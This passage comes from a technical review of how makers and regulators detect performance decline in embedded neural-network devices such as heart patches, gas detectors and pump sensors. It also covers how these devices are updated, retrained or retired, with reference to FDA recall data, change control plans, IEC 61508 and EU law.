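The form also cannot record the failures that matter most here. Its three event types are malfunction, injury and death. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. That is not necessarily a malfunction, since one in five patients given that prediction should be healthy. If the device predicts 80% for 100 patients and only 30 of them are ill, its predictions are clearly wrong, but no individual case shows this. The form cannot capture drift either, because drift is a change across a population and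 the form describes one patient.

The number of reports about a device is a poor measure of its safety. Nobody knows how often people used each device, so the reports cannot be turned into failure rates. Many of the 275 reports on the glucose monitor described mistakes by users. A platform that forwards patients' heart signals and alarms to clinicians had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

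Babic and colleagues propose that makers report quarterly on changes in their training data and in the conditions of use. That would help with known changes, such as a move into a new patient group, but not with changes the maker has not noticed.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), a review of the wider evidence, also finds that passive reports show that harm occurs but rarely separate the AI's role from that of the hardware, the data transfer or the user. In one study it cites, 16% of 266 reports on devices with machine learning described harm and 4% described near misses. The share of near misses is probably low because people seldom report them.

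### What recall studies show

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched the 950 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list to the agency's recall database. They found recalls for 60 devices, or 6.3%. They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one recall event, which gave 182 events. Of these, 109 concerned wrong diagnoses or measurements and 44 concerned a delay or loss of function.

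Seventy-nine recall events (43.4%) came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. This is a share of events, and one device can account for several. Only 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year. Recently cleared devices had also had little time for a late recall. Still, the early recalls suggest that many faults were present at release, when better testing might have found them. They are weak evidence about drift, which takes longer to develop and is harder to notice.

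Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. These figures come from an observational study, which cannot show that missing validation caused the recalls.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices from authorisation until their first recall or the end of August 2024. They found that 43 (4.8%) were recalled, after a median of 458 days.

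| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices on the list | 950 | 903 |
| Recalls counted up to | November 2024 | 31 August 2024 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Main unit of analysis | Pairing of a recall number and a device | Device |

The longer list and later cut-off explain part of the difference, but they are unlikely to account for all 17 additional recalled devices. The two teams probably also matched recalls to devices differently. Counting events instead of devices explains the figure of 182, but not the gap between 6.3% and 4.8%, because both percentages are shares of devices.

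Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices on official websites in 18 European countries. If their matching was right, 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source. Devices with a European safety notice had a much higher risk of recall, but a notice often announces the same correction as the recall, so it may have come too late to serve as a warning.

Few of the devices in either study are embedded. In the 2026 data, 692 of the 903 devices were for radiology, 664 were software-only, and only six were implants. Recalls affected 12.1% of the 239 devices that combined software and hardware, and 2.1% of the software-only devices. Because the 239 include large hospital scanners, and a recall may concern a battery or a cable, these figures do not measure the recall rate of neural networks on microcontrollers.

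### The FDA's contract with ECRI

The FDA acknowledged in a request for comments on real-world performance that tests on stored data do not predict well how a device will behave in changing conditions, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it had since won an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices.

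*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes the FDA's contract with ECRI, which involves an advisory group of US hospitals, 12 months of data from devices in use, and public dashboards. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so a full year of data will probably not be ready before spring 2028. ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory, according to a Taiwanese news report, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026). When ECRI's chief executive first described the contract, in a speech in November, he did not give its price or name any participating hospitals (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

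ECRI had already opened its voluntary reporting network to AI errors. ECRI reports a survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality and safety, in which 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong and 35% were not sure whether they had. The sample is small and most of the tools were not embedded devices. But the fact that about a third of these specialists were unsure suggests that a voluntary network will miss many errors.

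The hospital data could reveal differences between sites that no single hospital can see. They can reveal missed events only if hospitals send more than a device's alerts, because alerts alone leave out the events the device missed, as in any review of alarms. For a bedside monitor, the hospital may have other records to compare with, but for a patch worn at home, it usually has only what the patch transmitted. The project does not cover industrial devices.

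### Failure data in industry

Industrial plants run regular proof tests, which hospitals mostly lack. The plant normally keeps the results in its own maintenance records, and the maker sees them only if the plant returns the unit or shares the data.

Plants use these records to check the assumptions behind the SIL calculation. If devices fail more often than the designers assumed, the operator can shorten the test interval, add automatic diagnostics or buy different devices, according to a talk in the Pepperl+Fuchs slides. The same talk cites a British study of control system failures in which 20% of the causes were changes after commissioning and 15% were in operation and maintenance, neither of which a manufacturer would see by looking only at its own factory.

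One plant rarely has enough devices to notice that they fail more often than expected. For example, 100 gas detectors run for a total of 876,000 hours a year. If each has one dangerous undetected failure per million hours, the plant should find 0.9 failures a year on average. If the real rate is three times as high, it should find 2.6. A plant that investigates after three failures in a year would notice the higher rate only about half the time. Fifty such plants together would find about 131 failures instead of 44, a difference too large to be due to chance.

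Some industries pool their data on equipment failures. Oil and gas companies have shared equipment failure data through the OREDA project since the 1980s. In the German process industry, the user association NAMUR collects fault data from operators. One evaluation counts 282 faults in sensors, 13 in logic units and 248 in actuators such as valves. Sharing is largely voluntary, and many plants keep their figures to themselves because failures can interest competitors, insurers and courts.

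These databases would also be slow to reveal a bad network. They record devices that failed a test or broke down, not leaks that a working detector missed. A category such as "sensor" does not show which version of the weights the device was running. Operators would have to record missed leaks as well as failed parts, and they could identify the weights by adding the firmware version to each entry.

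Medical device reports are compulsory and partly public, but contain little information about each failure. Industrial records are often detailed, but hardly anyone outside the plant can read them. A buyer of many detectors can partly overcome this by requiring in the purchase contract that buyer and supplier exchange proof-test results.

### Battery life, privacy and cost

Battery life limits data collection less than one might expect. Suppose a radio draws 10 milliamps and transfers 100 kilobytes a second. The full ECG from a patch takes up about 35 megabytes a day at 16 bits per reading, and sending it uses about 1 milliamp-hour. Over 14 days, that is 6% of a 220 milliamp-hour coin cell. Over a year it would be 350 milliamp-hours, so a sensor that must run for a year on one such cell cannot send everything. But sending one random ten-second window a day would use only 0.04 milliamp-hours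 a year, plus the energy for setting up each connection. With 10,000 patches in use, the maker would have its 20,000 windows in two days. Slow long-range radio links are harder to use, because a message may hold only about 50 bytes and one window would need 80 messages.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because sampling quiet windows means collecting health data from people to whom nothing has happened, and an ECG can help identify its owner. The maker can reduce the risk by taking short windows, removing names and deleting the signal after labelling. The maker still needs the batch, the firmware version and some details about the patient, and in a clinic with three wearers these details may be enough to identify someone. Cameras that guard machines raise the same problem for workers, and vibration data can reveal how much a plant produces.

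The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposes two cheaper measures: retesting devices periodically on existing test data, and registries that combine figures from many health systems without exposing patients or trade secrets. The registries are well suited to comparing devices across a fleet. Retesting is much less useful for an embedded network with fixed weights, because it would catch a corrupted weight or a faulty update, as a stored test input on the chip would, but not a change in the patient population.

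The parties also disagree about who should do the work. Trade groups and the device maker Olympus told the FDA that existing quality rules are enough, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. These rules cover feedback, complaints, defective products and post-market surveillance. A maker could run a sampling programme under them, but complaint handling starts only when someone complains, so it would miss a silent failure.

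Hospitals say that makers should monitor the devices and that many hospitals lack the resources to do it, according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association wrote its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations. Small and rural hospitals may have neither the staff nor the technology for monitoring, according to 24x7's *AHA urges FDA adopt risk based oversight AI enabled medical devices*. For embedded devices, the hospitals have the stronger argument, because only the maker can decide what the device records and sends.

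A large maker can afford the labelling. If experts cost 60 euros an hour, the 28 hours for one check cost about 1,700 euros, and quarterly checks cost about 6,700 euros a year. Spread over 10,000 devices, that is 67 cents per device a year. A smaller fleet needs just as many windows, so a maker with 200 devices would pay about 34 euros per device a year, and each device would have to supply 100 windows a quarter. The events would also come from far fewer patients or machines, which makes the check weaker. Small makers of similar devices could share the cost of labelling, but they cannot pool the results, because each network misses different events.

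## Updating, freezing or retiring a released model

When monitoring shows that a network has become less accurate, its maker can replace it, keep it but change how people use the device, or take the device out of service. Replacement is routine for some medical software. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised AI devices for radiology had received a new software version. But radiology software mostly runs on hospital computers with a network connection and plenty of storage.

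### Why embedded devices are hard to update

Suppose a vibration sensor receives updates over a slow long-range radio that carries 50 bytes per message. Sending a 100-kilobyte network takes 2,000 messages, and if the radio operator allows each sensor ten messages a day, the transfer lasts 200 days. If each message keeps the receiver on for two seconds at 10 milliamps, the update uses about 11 milliamp-hours, or 5% of a 220 milliamp-hour coin cell. If a device has no radio, a technician has to visit it and update it by cable.

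To update safely, a device also needs room for a second copy of its software, so that it can go back to the old version. For example, a chip with 512 kilobytes of flash memory cannot hold two copies of a 280-kilobyte program and its 100 kilobytes of weights, which need 760 kilobytes. One program and two sets of weights need 480 kilobytes, which leaves 32 for a small start-up program and a log. The maker can then replace the weights safely, but the new network must have the same layers and size as the old one, and the radio code cannot be fixed this way.

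An implant has to be updated wirelessly, and a long transfer drains its battery. Only surgery can replace the battery, so the patient needs the next operation sooner. Where explosive gas may be present, a plant may have to stop the process or show that the air is free of gas before a technician can open a detector and plug in an ordinary laptop. The plant also needs other protection while the detector is off.

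The maker also has to test the new network on as many independent events as the old one and often has to get it approved again.

### A remote update step by step

In the usual design, the flash memory has two slots. The device runs the version in one slot and writes the new version into the other.

| Step | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signing | The maker tests the final file, adds the device type and a version number, and signs it with a secret digital key | Someone signs the wrong file or steals the key |
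| 2. Transfer | The device collects the pieces in the unused slot while the old version keeps working | The link breaks or the battery runs out |
| 3. Verification | The device uses a built-in public key to confirm that the maker signed the file and that nothing has changed it | The check ignores the hardware version, so the file does not suit the sensor |
| 4. Waiting | The device waits until a restart is safe | The machine never stops, so the update waits for weeks |
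| 5. Trial start | The device restarts with the new version and marks it as being on trial | Power fails while the device writes the mark |
| 6. Self-test | The new version classifies stored windows, checks the sensor and its own timing, and contacts the server | The test does not cover the fault |
| 7. Decision | If the tests pass, the device keeps the new version. If they fail or the program hangs, it restarts with the old one | The device decides too early |

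The signature on an update verifies who made the file, but not how well the network performs. Automatic rollback to the previous version responds only to crashes and failed tests, so a new network that passes the self-test but misses 5% of arrhythmias instead of 2% stays on the device.

Step 6 requires contact with the server because an update that breaks the radio also blocks every later update. But if the device is out of range at that moment, it will reject a good update. A reasonable compromise is to let the trial last several days.

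Security engineers want a device to refuse old versions, because an attacker who reinstalls one can exploit a flaw that the maker has since fixed, but safety engineers want to be able to restore the previous version if the new one performs worse. The device can allow this during the trial and refuse older versions afterwards. If the new network turns out to be worse after the trial has ended, the maker has to send the old weights again under a new version number.

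An update can also disrupt the checks for drift. A new network produces different values in its layers, so the old baseline for those values no longer applies, and a baseline rebuilt in the field may include drift that has already occurred. The device should therefore keep its baseline for the raw readings, which do not depend on the network, and the maker should supply new limits for the layer values.

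A bad update can make 10,000 devices fail together if they all receive it on the same night, so makers often update a few first. A maker can learn more if those few devices run both the old and new networks but act only on the old one's answers. If 100 heart-monitoring patches do this with ten-second windows, and the networks disagree on one window in 1,000, the patches produce 864 disagreements a day. Experts can review these in 72 minutes at five seconds each. If 40 of the windows contain an arrhythmia, and the new network caught 28 and the old one 12, the new one is probably more sensitive. Two equally good networks would produce a split at least this favourable to the new one less than 1% of the time, if the 40 events are independent. The review does not reveal arrhythmias that both networks miss, but these do not affect which network is more sensitive. The devices need enough memory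 and processor time to run both networks.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) spares a US maker a new 510(k) for the changes it covers. The maker submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends three parts:

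- **Description of modifications:** the changes the maker intends to make, such as retraining the network on new recordings.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will develop, test and release each change, including the results a new version must achieve.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will control the risks.

The guidance also covers labelling and when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan doesn't permit new intended uses, unrestricted replacement of the model or autonomous learning in general.

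Few makers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found them for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If both counts were right, 2023 and 2025 together would have produced only about 15 plans, which is unlikely because makers had become more familiar with them by 2025. The two teams probably counted differently, but both found plans for only a minority of devices.

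The public documents for 72% of the 43 plans covered the three parts and a way of notifying users, which were all the elements Dabek and colleagues looked for. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that, among the plans that described notification, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions and only 30% on writing to users directly. Users may miss labelling changes because few people reread the manual of a device they already own.

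Apple's irregular rhythm notification is a good example because its detection software runs on the watch itself, although a watch is far more powerful than a microcontroller. The watch measures the pulse with light and records the intervals between beats in short stretches called tachograms. Software classifies each one, and the watch notifies the wearer of possible atrial fibrillation when enough in a row are irregular. In 2023 Apple filed a 510(k) for a version that differed from the existing one only in the plan, and the FDA cleared it in 87 days, according to the summary in Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature (IRNF)*.

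The plan allows Apple to change the threshold at which a tachogram counts as irregular, and to retrain the algorithm on more data if its architecture and number of parameters stay the same. Each new version must match the 2023 one in sensitivity and specificity. Apple must also test it on a group that meets minimum shares for age, sex, race and skin tone. Apple must freeze each version before release, so the algorithm does not learn on the watch.

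Apple may also change how many irregular tachograms in a row trigger a notification, and over what period. For these changes, the summary lists only one test, equivalence in positive predictive value (the share of notifications that are correct). That test could miss a loss of sensitivity. For example, if 200 wearers have atrial fibrillation and the watch notifies 160 of them and 40 people without it, 80% of notifications are correct. A stricter rule that notifies 120 of the 200 and 25 people without the condition raises that share to 83% but misses 40 more people with atrial fibrillation. The full plan is not public and may include a safeguard against this.

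The FDA also cleared a plan for updating the algorithm that judges whether a blood oxygen signal from Empatica's wrist monitor is good enough to use. The algorithm runs in a phone app, which is easier to update than the wristband. According to Innolitics, a new version must agree with the cleared one on at least 90% of outputs, and the oxygen readings must be at least as accurate as before. The agreement requirement prevents large improvements to the algorithm as well as large declines.

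Makers have begun to use the plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the maker of Fibresolve retrained its model under one. Fibresolve is diagnostic software for lung disease, not an embedded device. The retrained model had to meet the original sensitivity and specificity targets on patients who were not in the training data, and the maker compared the new model's performance in subgroups with the previous version's.

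A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) shortens the time between deciding to retrain a model and releasing the new version, but it doesn't help the maker notice that retraining is necessary. Comparing the new version with the original is useful only on recent test data, because a network retrained for today's patients may do worse than the original on old recordings.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published guidance on predetermined change control plans for software, but it doesn't cover other kinds of change, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). For an embedded device, a new electrode or amplifier can matter as much as new weights. In a separate draft, the FDA has proposed extending these plans to all devices.

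### Planned changes under the AI Act and IEC 61508

Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. Changes that the maker defined in advance and the first assessment covered do not count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's approach, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely the maker must define the changes. The MDR also has no matching concept of substantial modification, so a change could be acceptable under one law and need approval under the other. These duties will not apply to medical devices before August 2028, if they apply directly at all.

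IEC 61508 has no provision for approving changes in advance. The maker must record each proposed change, analyse its effect on safety, and then repeat development from the earliest stage it affects. This can be quick for ordinary software, because engineers can show that a correction to one module does not affect the others.

Retraining changes nearly all of a network's weights, so none of the old evidence about its detection rate carries over automatically. The electronics and arithmetic library may stay the same, which saves some work. But the maker has to repeat the tests of the converted file and of performance on independent events, and the certifier has to decide whether the certificate covers the new version. A maker could agree with its certifier in advance on the test data and pass marks, to gain some of the benefits of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The certifier would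 still judge the finished network instead of a description of it, which is safer but slower.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for products that connect to a network or another device, such as a vibration sensor with a radio. Medical devices that fall under the MDR are exempt. Makers must fix security vulnerabilities without delay, normally through free updates, for at least five years unless the product has a shorter expected life. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. Most of the other duties take effect on 11 December 2027.

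Suppose researchers find a flaw in the Bluetooth library of a certified gas detector. The Act pushes the maker to replace the library quickly, but IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis and new tests, and the certificate covers only the old version. A rushed patch could stop the detector from closing the gas valve, but an attacker who exploits the flaw might be able to do the same.

The Act reduces this conflict by having makers separate security updates from other changes where technically feasible. Its preamble also exempts products for industrial settings from automatic updates that could interfere with operations, so a plant can install a patch during a planned stop. The best technical solution is to put the radio on its own chip, where a patch cannot alter the weights or the valve control. If everything shares one processor, even a correct patch may take processor time away from the network,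 so the maker has to repeat the timing tests.

The Act does not treat declining accuracy as a vulnerability. A maker could therefore still comply if it patched a leak detector's radio for five years while the neural network missed more and more leaks.

### Changing the threshold, the sensor or the permitted use

A maker can sometimes restore a device's performance by changing a decision threshold instead of the weights. A threshold is only a few bytes, so it fits in a single radio message, and the maker can test a new one by recalculating the results from stored scores. Darvishi recommends documenting and testing these decision rules and versioning them with the model. If technicians adjust thresholds on site without recording the changes, the maker can no longer compare devices across the fleet.

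If a gas detector's sensor loses 30% of its response, lowering the alarm threshold from 20 to 14 makes it react to the same concentration as before, but the electrical noise does not change. If the reading in clean air varies around zero with a standard deviation of 4, the threshold falls from 5 standard deviations above zero to 3.5. With one independent reading a minute, false alarms rise from about one in seven years to about 120 a year. Recalibrating the detector in software by dividing every reading by 0.7 has the same effect because it also amplifies the noise.

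Replacing the sensor fixes the problem, as long as the new one behaves like those in the training data. Neither a new sensor nor a new threshold helps with the pump whose new bearings run roughly even when healthy. Just over half of the worn bearings in that pump produce smooth readings, so a threshold low enough to catch them would raise an alarm for almost every reading.

The maker can also narrow the permitted use, for example by excluding the new bearing type. In *ARC-2*, a draft from a robotics company, Eide and Holt (2026) argue that the operator should restrict or suspend a robot that has got worse. If its surroundings have changed instead, the old approval no longer fits, and the operator should either have the robot reapproved for the new conditions or redefine where it may work. They also want every confirmed failure to become a compulsory test in the next approval.

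Restricting a device's permitted uses in the manual takes little work, but the device can only enforce limits it can measure. A pump sensor can detect that the speed is outside its range and report that it cannot assess the bearing, but it cannot detect that a technician has fitted a bearing the new manual excludes. The technician may never have seen that manual.

### Expiry dates and retirement

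An expiry date helps when a maker cannot tell whether a device still works. The maker can derive one from how fast its evidence ages. In the earlier example of ageing evidence, the maker's confidence after t years is 0.95 × 0.9ᵗ. If it wants at least 80%, then

t ≤ ln(0.80 / 0.95) / ln 0.9 ≈ 1.6 years

so the device needs new evidence or a replacement network after about 19 months. The 10% yearly chance of a change that spoils the evidence is a guess for most products, so the date is only as good as the guess, but writing it down forces the maker to state how long it trusts its own tests.

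A device should give notice weeks before that date. Once the date arrives, it should raise a technical alarm but keep measuring, because a gas detector that switches itself off leaves the plant unprotected. It also needs a clock or counter that survives a battery change.

Replacing a released model is much easier in disposable devices. The maker of a 14-day patch can put a new network into the next production batch and never update a patch in use. If patches have a shelf life of a year, the last ones with the old network go out of use about a year and two weeks after the change.

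Retirement is the last option, and the maker has to compare the device with what will replace it. A pump sensor that now detects 80% of worn bearings instead of 98% may still be better than nothing. But if the plant inspects its pumps less often because of the sensor, it has to restore those inspections before removing it, and probably as soon as it learns of the decline. Surgery to remove an implant carries risks, so doctors may prefer to leave it in place, switch off the unreliable function and give the patient an external monitor. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that the long-term effects of withdrawing medical AI are still poorly quantified.

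### Learning on the device

A device could also adapt its own network, which needs no radio link and keeps the data private. Pavan and colleagues describe promising uses in a May 2026 survey. One system trained on muscle signals as they arrived and predicted hand movements on later days about as accurately as a model trained offline. Another ran on a processor inside a motion sensor, with only 8 kilobytes of memory, and corrected the sensor's readings for the effects of heat.

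Most of the applied systems keep the main part of the network fixed and retrain only a small final part, so memory is not always the obstacle. A network that reduces each ECG window to 32 values and chooses among four rhythms has 32 × 4 + 4 = 132 weights in its final layer. Two hundred stored examples of 32 values take up 6.4 kilobytes at one byte per value. But if the fixed part discards the information that distinguishes a new fault, retraining the final layer cannot recover it.

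The survey's only real application under continuing drift is sensor calibration, so makers have little evidence where they need it most. None of the works on continuing drift reports how much energy the learning takes, although a device that keeps learning uses that energy throughout its life. Most methods also assume a supply of correct labels. A network can forget old knowledge while it learns new patterns, and preventing this usually requires storing old examples.

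Calibration avoids the label problem because the reference measurement provides the correct answer. A heart patch has no such reference, so training it on its own confident answers could reinforce its mistakes, much as the fan monitor described earlier would come to classify a damaged blade as normal.

Checking the results is harder still. If 10,000 patches each adapt to their wearer, the maker has 10,000 different networks, and testing each for 99% sensitivity would take 299 independent events per network, or almost three million in total. Pavan and colleagues note that researchers instead replay stored recordings as if they were arriving live, because the final network does not exist when the test is run. A maker could do this for 59 patients, each standing for one device. If all 59 networks met the required sensitivity, the maker could be 95% confident that at least 95% of devices would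 meet it in similar conditions. But measuring each network's sensitivity would require many labelled arrhythmias from every patient.

As a safeguard, the device can keep a fixed copy of the original network and a few recordings with known answers. If the adapted network gets these wrong, the device returns to the original. A recording of a broken fan, for example, would show if the monitor had learned to treat the damage as normal, but the check would not detect mistakes on faults missing from the stored set.

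Regulators have mostly avoided the question of who checks networks that keep learning after release. According to RegDesk's summary of the FDA's 2023 draft, a PCCP should state whether software makes the changes automatically or people take part. In November 2024, Healthcare Dive reported an FDA official as saying that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device. *AEGIS*, published in October 2026, describes the AI devices on the market as generally locked after authorisation. In industry, ISO/IEC's TR 5469 keeps networks that learn in the field out of safety functions. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessor to examine self-evolving safety components before sale, but that assessor does not see the thousands of versions that develop afterwards.

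The technician who brings the test gas for a gas detector can check the new calibration on the spot with a second concentration that the device did not learn from. The maker of an event detector can collect recordings from many devices, retrain one network centrally, and send the same tested version to all of them.
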